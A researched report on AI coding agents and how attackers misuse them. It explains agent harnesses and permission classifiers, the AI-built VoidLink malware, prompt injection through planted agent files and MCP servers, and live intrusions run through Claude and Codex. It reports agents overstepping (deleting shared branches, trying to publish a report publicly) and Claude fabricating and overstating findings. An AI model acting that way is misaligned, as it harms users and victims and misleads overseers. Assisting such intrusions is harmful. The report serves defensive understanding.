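# AI-Native Development Environments and the Misuse of Coding Agents

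## What is an AI-native development environment, and what can its agent do?

An AI-native development environment is a code editor or command-line tool designed around an AI agent that does much of the programming itself. Examples include Cursor, ByteDance's TRAE, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs programs and checks the result. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), legitimate software teams began working this way during 2025, and so did some attackers, including one person who used TRAE to build VoidLink, a malware framework that investigators at first thought was the work of a team.

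The companies behind these tools therefore have to stop some people from building attacks without getting in the way of the many other users. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, reports that 84% of the 49,000 developers in a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI coding tools, and 51% used them daily.

Coding agents do more than the code completion tools and chatbots that came before them. Code completion suggests the next few lines as the developer types, usually based on the open file, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. A chatbot can write a whole program, but someone has to copy it into a file, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. An agent does these steps itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the difference comes from tools, which let a model that could otherwise only respond with text open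 files, run commands and search the web. Claude Code can run any command that the user could type at the terminal.

### The agent loop

A model and a harness share the work. The model takes in text and produces text, and it normally runs on a provider's servers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions, and it often runs on the developer's machine. When a job requires action, the model emits a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", and the harness carries it out, so the model never touches a file directly.

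*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's tool. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a tool call or a final message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

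A small, harmless task shows how the work is divided. Suppose a web shop's code has a function that adds up the customer's basket, and a test to check that an empty basket costs zero. The test fails, and the developer types "fix the failing tests". The order of events in this example follows Anthropic's account of what Claude Code might do with that request.

1. The harness builds the prompt. In Codex, the developer's sentence comes last, after general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, any guidance stored in the project, and the name of the current folder. No one has to approve anything yet.

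2. The model returns a tool call that asks for a test run. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, and here a human may come in. Claude Code's Manual mode stops and asks the developer before it runs a shell command. Its Auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions, passes most such decisions to a classifier, a separate automated check that allows or blocks the action. Codex takes another route, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes: by default it runs commands in the project folder without asking, inside a sandbox that cuts off the network and limits where the agent can write.

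3. The harness returns the test output, and the model finds in it that the function gave back nothing where the test expected zero. It asks for a search of the project and then for the contents of the right file. The harness supplies both, normally without troubling the developer, since reading a project file changes nothing.

4. The model works out a plan, which here amounts to one line: if the basket is empty, return zero. In Claude Code's Plan mode the agent has to stop at this point and show the developer the proposal before it edits any source file. In the other modes the plan is simply more text in the conversation, and the work goes on.

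5. The model writes the new line into another tool call. Claude Code's harness saves a copy of the old file, so that the developer can undo the change, and then makes the edit. Manual mode asks first. Codex asks only if the file lies outside the project.

6. The model requests a second test run, under the same permission rules as before. The empty-basket test now passes, but a different test fails, because the new line returns a bare number where the rest of the program expects an amount with a currency. The harness sends back that error, the model corrects the line, and the harness runs the tests a third time.

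7. Everything passes. The model produces a short message to that effect with no tool call attached, and the harness hands control back to the developer.

Codex sends the whole conversation at every round, so the server that runs the model receives the project's files, the commands and the error messages as well as the developer's words. That server does not have to belong to OpenAI, because a user can point the Codex harness at any service that supports the same interface. The harness and the model are separable, so using one does not guarantee the safeguards built into the other.

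### Features around the loop

An instruction file is a text file in the project that the agent reads as standing guidance. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use a shared format, AGENTS.md, to record build commands, tests and project rules. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) advises developers to include only what an agent could not safely assume, such as which folders hold machine-generated code. Kearns also warns that the file does not replace access controls.

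The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers functions, such as querying a database or controlling a web browser, and the harness adds them to the tools the model can call. The specification classes these tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires the user's consent before an agent invokes one, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP tools.

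A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take in at once), and it reports back to the main agent when it finishes. Teams can define a reusable subagent in a short text file. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives a security reviewer, a test writer and a proofreader as examples.

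Saved memory carries information between sessions, which otherwise start with no record of earlier conversations. Claude Code takes notes as it works, such as on the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them when a new session starts.

Agents can also run unattended. By April 2026, Anthropic offered scheduled tasks that ran on its cloud servers as often as once an hour, without permission prompts and even when the user's computer was off. According to Anthropic's description in May, such a task can also start when another program calls it or when something happens in a code repository.

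### Why the same features serve an attacker

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to compromised machines and receives their replies. Lateral movement is the spread from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

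Much of the work of developing malware and exploits is ordinary software work. Malware has modules, bugs and tests. When an exploit fails, someone has to read the error message, change the code and try again, and the agent loop can take over that work. The environment's other features are also useful to attackers. An instruction file can hold the design of a malware framework as well as that of a web shop, and subagents can divide up the work on either. Stored notes and unattended runs save attackers time, as they do for developers.

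Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, concluded from cases and forum posts in January and February 2026 that criminals were adopting developers' tools and working methods rather than developing their own AI. However, most of the forum users were still typing one-off requests for malware, as if into a search engine, and had no structured workflow, which is a reason for caution about how widespread the change is. The firm suspects that more capable attackers leave fewer traces on forums, which is plausible but also means that forum posts cannot establish how many such attackers there are. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a later case in which criminals did use these features. A financially motivated group combined an AI coding chatbot with a set of agent instructions to make a multi-agent attack framework. After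 breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the group planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours.

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, which is why people in the field call security work dual-use. A company that learns of a flaw in its software may need a working exploit to find out whether the flaw is dangerous. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, routinely use lateral movement in their work.

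RAPTOR, a free framework published by established security researchers, is an example of this overlap. It consists largely of text files that turn Claude Code into a specialist in offensive security. With those files loaded, the agent examines code for flaws, feeds programs malformed input to see whether they break, writes exploits and ranks the findings by importance. Check Point Research does not consider RAPTOR malicious, but found a forum user sharing it as a ready-made tool for attack and defence. Researchers and intruders can use the same files, and the difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. The code and tool calls usually don't show this, and a user can claim to have permission whether or not it is true.

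### Misuse, hijacking and overstepping

Discussions of "dangerous coding agents" often run together three situations that differ in who wants the harm.

An agent oversteps when it takes a harmful action that its user did not ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. Anthropic attributes the logged incidents to overeagerness. When it described the design of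 auto mode, it wrote that it was not then seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice.

In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and an innocent user's agent reads them and acts on them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. On 8 September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group published an account of a criminal group it tracks as UNC6780, which had compromised packages on several of the main public sites for open-source software. According to Coker, UNC6780's malware placed files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. That alone would only disguise the files, but the malware also inserted instructions meant to make the assistants run the attackers' commands, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6780 also published doctored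 copies of MCP servers. A hijacked agent is useful to a thief because it works with the access rights of the developer who started it, as John Cranney of the training company Secure Code Warrior told Lazzaro in 2025.

In misuse, the user is the attacker and the agent does what the user wants. The victim is someone else, who may never have used a coding agent. This case is easy to overlook because much of the safety engineering in these products is meant to protect the user. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about auto mode in August 2026, he named two problems, accidental damage and prompt injection. Anthropic's list of threats for auto mode omits malicious users and has four entries: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with aims of its own.

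That is a reasonable choice for a permission system, but it limits what such a system can do about misuse. The auto mode classifier judges an action largely by whether the user authorised it. Anthropic designed it never to approve some categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The user also controls the approval prompts and sandbox settings on a private machine, so an attacker who runs the agent can click "approve" or switch the prompts off. The attacker cannot so easily change the model's refusal to do the work or the checks that a provider runs on its own servers.

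## How was the VoidLink malware built in a commercial AI development environment?

VoidLink targets Linux, the operating system that most cloud servers run. After breaking into a machine, an intruder can install the malware to keep access, steal passwords and keys, and move on to other machines. Most of what the public knows about how VoidLink was made comes from a server that the developer briefly left open by mistake. Check Point Research downloaded the source code, the plans and some files saved by TRAE, ByteDance's AI development environment. Without this material, the published account might still attribute VoidLink to a team of professionals.

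### From a team to one developer

A Check Point researcher found VoidLink in December 2025 on VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a file and see how many antivirus engines flag it. The researcher told the podcast Cybersecurity Today that it stood out from the recycled open-source malware uploaded there every day because its author used Zig, an unusual programming language, and included several rootkits, which hide malware from a machine's owner. It was also labeled "version 3.0", which suggested a long history. New builds kept appearing on its command server, and the researcher could barely keep up with the added features.

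Check Point Research published its first analysis, *Unveiling VoidLink*, on 13 January 2026. It described a web dashboard, 37 plugins and code that could recognise five cloud providers. The firm credited "developers" with expertise in several programming languages and thought they probably meant to sell the product. It had seen no evidence of infections.

The leaked documents at first made the mistake worse. While the researcher was away over Christmas, colleagues found an open directory on the server, a misconfiguration that lets any visitor list and download the files. The files included work plans for three teams, which the researchers took at face value. They then compared the schedule with the builds they had been downloading and found that the software was advancing much faster than planned.

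On 20 January, Check Point Research revised its conclusion in *VoidLink* (2026). It now believed that one person had probably directed TRAE SOLO, the agent in TRAE's paid tier, and that the agent had produced both the plans and the code. TRAE automatically saves helper files containing parts of the user's guidance, and the developer had apparently copied these to the server with the source code. Check Point suspects but is not sure that the developer worded some of the guidance to get past the model's safeguards.

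The researchers do not know which model was used to build VoidLink. Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae* described a version of Trae that gave users free access to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the use of Trae does not show which company made the model. ByteDance does not appear to have responded publicly to Check Point's findings.

### Spec-driven development

Check Point calls the developer's method spec-driven development, a way of managing work that legitimate teams also use. The developer first writes a specification of what the software should do, then turns it into a plan and divides the plan into tasks. The agent starts writing code only after that, and tests show whether each task is finished. If a team were adding refunds to a web shop, for example, the specification would state who can get one, the plan would name the parts of the program to change, and one task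 might be the confirmation email.

Written plans also make up for an agent's lack of memory between sessions. VoidLink's Chinese-language documents included schedules, coding standards, progress reports and test results. They divided the work among three fictional teams and into sprints, short blocks of work that each end with code that runs. The developer could save the result of each sprint and return to it if the agent broke something later.

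That left the developer acting as a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what to build and whether to accept the result. The recovered code followed the written standards so closely that Check Point had little doubt the agent had worked from them.

### Thirty weeks in one week

The oldest plan is dated 27 November 2025 and covers 20 weeks, but other leaked material describes VoidLink as a 30-week project. Check Point does not explain the difference, though the schedule may have grown as the agent added documents. Both figures are forecasts. A test report dated 4 December, seven days after the first plan, describes a working version with more than 88,000 lines of code. According to Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, the gap between the forecast and actual time arose because the model planned the project for human teams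 and then did the work itself.

The widely reported week of development runs from the oldest surviving plan, on 27 November, to the first working version, on 4 December. It excludes any earlier work, as well as later work that added features to VoidLink. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, refers to a development time of about two months, which it still thought a small team would have found hard to achieve without an AI tool.

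The line count needs similar care. More than 12,000 lines a day is far beyond what one person can type, so the figure is good evidence that a model generated the code or that the developer copied much of it from somewhere. But it is a poor measure of what the program could do, partly because models tend to write at length. In *Illuminating VoidLink*, Elastic Security Labs reported comments in the rootkit code that explained steps any experienced programmer would find obvious. Check Point does not say whether its total includes comments, tests or code the developer already had. Of the plugins Check Point Research examined for its first report, one was a test that did nothing, and another, compiled for a Mac, would not have worked.

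### Check Point's replication

To check its account, Check Point Research gave the recovered documents to TRAE and had the agent build the framework one sprint at a time. It used the ordinary version of TRAE because the documents already contained the design that SOLO had helped to produce. The agent's code came to resemble VoidLink's in structure and content. The model still affected the code's quality and style, but the documents were so detailed that they left little open to interpretation.

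The replication shows that a commercial tool can turn documents like these into code like VoidLink's, with a person doing almost none of the programming, which makes the rest of Check Point's account much more credible. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the documents prescribed the structure that the agent reproduced. Check Point shows work from the first two sprints but reports no measure of similarity, no timings and no test of a finished copy. The replication also skipped the design stage, so it shows that security professionals with a complete plan could get the agent to write the code, but not whether a beginner could have come up with the plan.

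### Did AI write it "almost entirely"?

Check Point claims that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely". The evidence supports this well as a description of who wrote the code, but it gives the developer too little credit for making VoidLink as a whole.

The agent had existing material to work from. The TRAE files refer to a small codebase, which Check Point believes the model later rewrote completely, and to a document that probably held the developer's early ideas for the command-and-control system. Someone also had to choose the features and test the results. In the Cybersecurity Today interview, the researcher argued that this takes knowledge of Linux, malware and systems engineering. The host objected that developers now use chatbots to write their specifications too. The researcher agreed that a model had helped write VoidLink's specifications, but maintained that a one-line request for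 such a framework would not have worked.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) on 16 January, four days before Check Point revealed the role of TRAE, and had only the malware samples to work from. It put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, citing debug messages in a perfectly uniform format and placeholder names such as "John Doe". It also saw signs of a skilled human in the deep knowledge of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the fluent technical comments in Chinese and the habits of an experienced intruder. Sysdig thought it most likely that a skilled developer supplied the expertise and architecture and used AI to speed up the routine parts.

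The leaked files confirm Sysdig's conclusion that AI helped build VoidLink, but they weaken its argument about how the work was divided between human and AI. A model wrote VoidLink's planning documents in Chinese, so fluent Chinese comments are no longer a sign of a human author. The kernel knowledge could also have come from a model, and the agent evidently did much more than the routine work.

Elastic Security Labs gave a lower estimate of the skill the developer needed than Sysdig or Check Point did. It had obtained a separate leak of VoidLink's rootkit code, which included ten successive attempts at one component. Elastic inferred that a person had tested each attempt on real systems and reported the errors to a model, which then tried again. It concluded that someone with moderate knowledge of Linux can now make a rootkit this way. That may be right, but none of these companies has identified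 the developer. They are all judging a person's skill from files that a model helped to write, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

### Later sightings

In February 2026 Cisco Talos reported VoidLink victims, mostly in the technology sector with some in financial services. It attributed the activity to a group it tracks as UAT-9921, which did not seem to use AI tools in the break-ins. The first victims dated from September 2025, more than two months before the oldest plan. Talos suggested that these victims had encountered version 1.0, while the leaked documents were about version 2.0.

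If Talos is right, the agent spent that week in November rebuilding a tool that was already usable. That would fit with the existing codebase and make the speed less remarkable. The version numbers are unreliable evidence, though, because the sample Check Point found in December was already labelled 3.0. Talos also could not rule out that the "victims" had agreed to a red team exercise, a form of penetration test. VoidLink records its operators' actions and has a separate view-only role, features that matter most to an organisation that has to answer to lawyers and managers.

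Elastic also inferred that real attacks had taken place, partly from two internet addresses in the developer's scripts. But one of those addresses belongs to the command server that Sysdig found in VoidLink samples, so the scripts may show the developer testing on a private machine.

### Why the finished program did not reveal how it was made

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, discarding the comments. The plans and the conversation with the agent were never part of the program. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security described the effect to Zorz (2026) in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. A malicious script isn't compiled, so its comments survive, and tidy comments on every function suggest that a model wrote it. In a compiled program, an analyst may have only the log messages to go on, and attackers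 often scramble the code to make it harder to read.

VoidLink was easier to read than most malware because many samples still contained debug symbols, which preserve the source code's function names, and one variant included some of its own source code, with comments. Sysdig had already suspected AI involvement, so Check Point Research overstated the point when it wrote in March that this involvement had been invisible until the leak. In *VoidLink*, Downing, a researcher at the security company Ontinue, examined one of the files listed in Check Point's first report and found start-up messages numbered in phases up to 8. There was no phase 7, and two different functions had the number 5. Downing thought that separate prompts had produced the messages and that nobody had checked the sequence, but this analysis came after Check Point had reported that AI was involved.

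The traces were easy to explain in other ways. Check Point first took the debug symbols as a sign of unfinished builds, which was reasonable, and the thorough documentation as a sign of a commercial product. Clear log messages are normal in professional software. Kaye pointed out that humans write some of the code with these features, and that malware developers were pasting in examples from the internet long before they could use a model to do it.

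The timestamps, the plans and the TRAE files showed how many people worked on VoidLink, how long they took and which tool they used. Even a firm finding that a model had helped would not have established these details. Investigators have often treated a large, well-made framework as evidence of a well-funded group, but VoidLink makes that inference much less reliable. Check Point now advises analysts to assume by default that AI helped develop malware, even when they see no sign of it.

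A more careful developer could have removed most of the clues, and the security company S2W expected the debugging text to disappear from later versions of VoidLink. The AI-built malware that analysts recognise is therefore likely to come disproportionately from careless developers. In November 2026 Kaye told Zorz that, to her knowledge, she had not analysed any malware in her current job that AI had written as fully as VoidLink. Compiled code reveals so little that she may have analysed some without being able to tell.

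## What have attackers done with coding agents in live operations?

VoidLink's developer used an agent to build malware, but other attackers have had coding agents run commands inside victims' networks. The public record of these live operations starts in August 2025. Most of it comes from three Anthropic reports on the misuse of its model, Claude, and much of the rest from researchers who obtained attackers' files. Anthropic tracks each actor under a label that begins with GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

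Attackers have delegated very different amounts of work to coding agents. An agent can be an engineering assistant, which writes code for a person to use. It can be an operator under direction, which carries out the break-in while a person picks the targets and directs the work. Or it can run unattended for hours or days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a similar range. A group often uses agents in several of these ways at once, so the labels describe tasks better than groups.

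### The agent as engineering assistant

Early misuse was mostly of this kind. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described it in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, attackers were copying text from chatbots to build malware and phishing messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. When Claude Code came out, they used it to write their scripts faster.

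By the spring of 2026, one person working with AI had targeted European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. This person, known as GTG-50029, was a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine that combined the newly stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other sources, including national health identifiers. Anyone who found the search engine could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

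The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some of them from minors. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions. Anthropic found that humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results across its cases. In this case, the hacktivist also published them. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, which had run for a month on stolen API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid service), but the search engine was on anonymously hosted sites that Anthropic does not control.

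Anthropic counts this campaign among the most autonomous it has seen because the hacktivist also managed subagents that probed targets, reviewed code and vetted findings. But much of the damage depended on software that one person built with an AI's help, and the damage would have been serious even if nothing had run unattended.

### The agent as operator under direction

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned the internet for ways in, collected passwords, moved through networks and copied out the data. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom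 notes.

The criminal supplied an instruction file with preferred methods and decided to extort these victims. The notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic states elsewhere in the same report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. The company banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity.

It is less clear how much the criminal left to the agent. In August, Anthropic said Claude made both strategic and tactical decisions, such as which data to take. In November, comparing the case with a newer one, it said humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions can be true, since an agent can choose files during a break-in that a person is steering. But they leave quite different impressions, which is a reason not to rank these cases too finely by how much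 the agent decided.

The newer case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a framework around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to subagents. The subagents mostly used open-source security tools, which they reached through MCP servers. After a person entered a target, the agents mapped its network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

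People still decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. These approvals were brief. In one example in the report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database theft, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic's shorter summary on its website puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

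The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so CyberScoop's opening statement that the company had claimed at least 30 breaches is wrong. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. There was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. If so, attackers may still have had access to the compromised systems after the bans stopped the group from using the agent.

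The intruder in a case from June 2026 lacked the resources and professionalism that Anthropic attributed to GTG-1002. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes how a friend of the group found the attacker on a server. The attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex there and was running break-ins from it, so the friend could copy the complete logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions before cleaning up the server. The Claude installation had come from a software developer whose own server was compromised in February.

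This attacker often gave Claude only a vague instruction, and the agent then researched the target's exposed systems, wrote exploits, checked that they worked, and collected data and passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude also wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating what the stolen data might sell for. The attacker's own role was to choose targets and make money from the break-ins. He may not have made any, since the logs document breaches of at least 14 companies but contain no confirmation that he profited.

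The safeguards rarely hindered him. Across all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data. OALABS identified the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old, and thought their age might have made them more likely to comply. The public knows about the case only because the server's owner noticed the intrusion. The attacker also did much to identify himself by asking Claude to help edit a CV that carried his full name.

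The operators in GTG-20006, by contrast, were probably professional spies. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic found the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision.

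Other parts of the Russian operation needed less attention from the operators. Agents monitored whether security products had recognised the group's malware and, if so, reworked it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access unattended. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind these workflows. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to detect their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that agents can now, "at least in theory", push this work back onto the defenders.

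Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations across the group's plans, scouting and live operations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, but the group breached fewer than that. It took email from at least eight organisations, exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

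### Unattended runs

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to leak it. Anthropic grouped several sets of suspected affiliates under the label GTG-50014. They used different tools but were in the same business. An operator would typically give the agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open. The agent would then explore the victim's systems, write and run scripts, and repeat until it had finished. Very often the operator did not understand those systems.

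One affiliate broke into a company that sells online software and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operation then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which open an account without a password, from over 40 corporate cloud environments. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another compromise, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

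The affiliates handled the extortion and the sale of data themselves. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also claimed that they could control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not report this as a finding. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and worked with victims and authorities to repair the damage.

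GTG-10007 used unattended agents for the slower work of searching for flaws that nobody else knew about. Anthropic thinks the group's Chinese-speaking operators were probably based in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive security job at a security company. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the two students as running the exploit research, but Anthropic describes them as part of a team.

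The team's agents examined the software of security and network products, wrote code to test suspected flaws and revised it when the tests failed. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the product's maker. Flaws reported by an agent still need to be confirmed. In their own lab, the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Separately, thirteen agents ran on a schedule to gather public material such as military documents and contract notices.

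The humans built the workflows, read their output and took part in break-ins once there was a way in. They did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although their automated workflows also probed foreign governments. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring. It calls the operation espionage and found that some of the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name a state sponsor.

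### Why autonomy and severity are separate

Autonomy affects how much an attacker can get done per hour of human attention. The harm depends more on whose systems the attacker reaches and what happens to the data. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes", and reports that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

GTG-10007's thirteen scheduled collectors ran with no human in the loop but did little direct harm, since the material they gathered was already public. One of the ShinyHunters attackers used Claude more like an engineering assistant, to understand a software vendor's interfaces and build tools for exporting data, and took data from thousands of the vendor's customers. The difference in harm came from the victim's position, since a company that holds data for thousands of others gives an attacker far more to steal than a public website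 does.

A highly automated attack can also fail to achieve its goal. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The actor stole one AI vendor's keys, but every route to the model failed.

If an agent makes each break-in cheaper, it becomes worthwhile to attack organisations that were previously too small or too awkward to bother with. Total harm can then rise even if no single attack gets worse. Anthropic makes this argument, and it seems right, but its cases cannot show how large the effect is because the company chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse.

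### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

The November 2025 report on GTG-1002 was criticized for not helping other defenders find the attackers and, separately, for not showing how much the AI had contributed.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the first complaint, which was that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can search their own systems for. Beaumont added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also faulted the omission. According to SC Media, major incident disclosures often come with such indicators, outside validation and statements from government agencies, especially when they blame a state. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators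 with companies and research labs under private agreements but did not want to make them public.

Indicators would have helped confirm that the break-ins happened but would have done little to settle the second complaint, because an address or a file fingerprint does not show whether a person, a script or a model was at work. Jen Easterly, the former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked what AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools, how often humans had to intervene and how reliable the agent's output was.

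Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and pace of requests and on patterns of activity, but didn't explain what counted as a unit of work. Scanning thousands of addresses is hard to compare with deciding which ministry to attack. The estimate also appears to leave out building the framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the system. He thought that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten, and that it still needed a human operator.

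Outside academics were divided in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them. The main question is whether Claude was choosing sensible next steps in unfamiliar networks, which ordinary scripts do poorly, or mostly running a sequence that people had laid out in advance, which scripts do well. Anthropic's account supports the first possibility, but without logs nobody outside Anthropic could judge how well Claude chose those steps.

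Anthropic's online summary also got the speed wrong. It first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error matters because the full report treats the pace as proof that the AI was working autonomously. A person at a keyboard can't send several requests per second, but any script can, so the pace is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of how much the model decided.

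Anthropic gave more detail about Claude's errors, reporting that the agent "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks with the models of 2025. By 2026, some attackers were using agents to check other agents' findings, and operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, so the obstacle has evidently become smaller.

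The attribution to China also raised doubts. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, when it could have built its own. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and the attackers may have preferred the better tool. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with known Chinese groups and on the choice of targets. He also mentioned that the hackers kept office hours and did not work weekends, which is suggestive but would be easy to fake.

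The September 2026 report largely addressed Beaumont's complaint by including indicators for several of the groups and much more detail about their tools and victims. Martin wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, but noted that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of the misuse it detects. Easterly's questions about reliability remain mostly unanswered because the cyber case studies include no error rates and very little about where Claude failed or needed help. Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, but outsiders cannot check this.

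### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Attackers' own logs are the best available answer to Easterly because they record the prompts, the agent's actions and its failures. The OALABS logs, which cover both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, independently support Anthropic's central claim that a person can direct a break-in with loose instructions and let the agent work out the technical details. But these logs came from an unusually careless attacker and may not represent how more skilled attackers work.

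Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a larger collection of files, which attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Google's Gemini. Talos found three kinds of activity, one of which was using AI as a malicious software engineer, in some cases to write very sophisticated code. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models, which are available only through their makers' services. The misuse in Anthropic's reports is therefore not limited to Claude.

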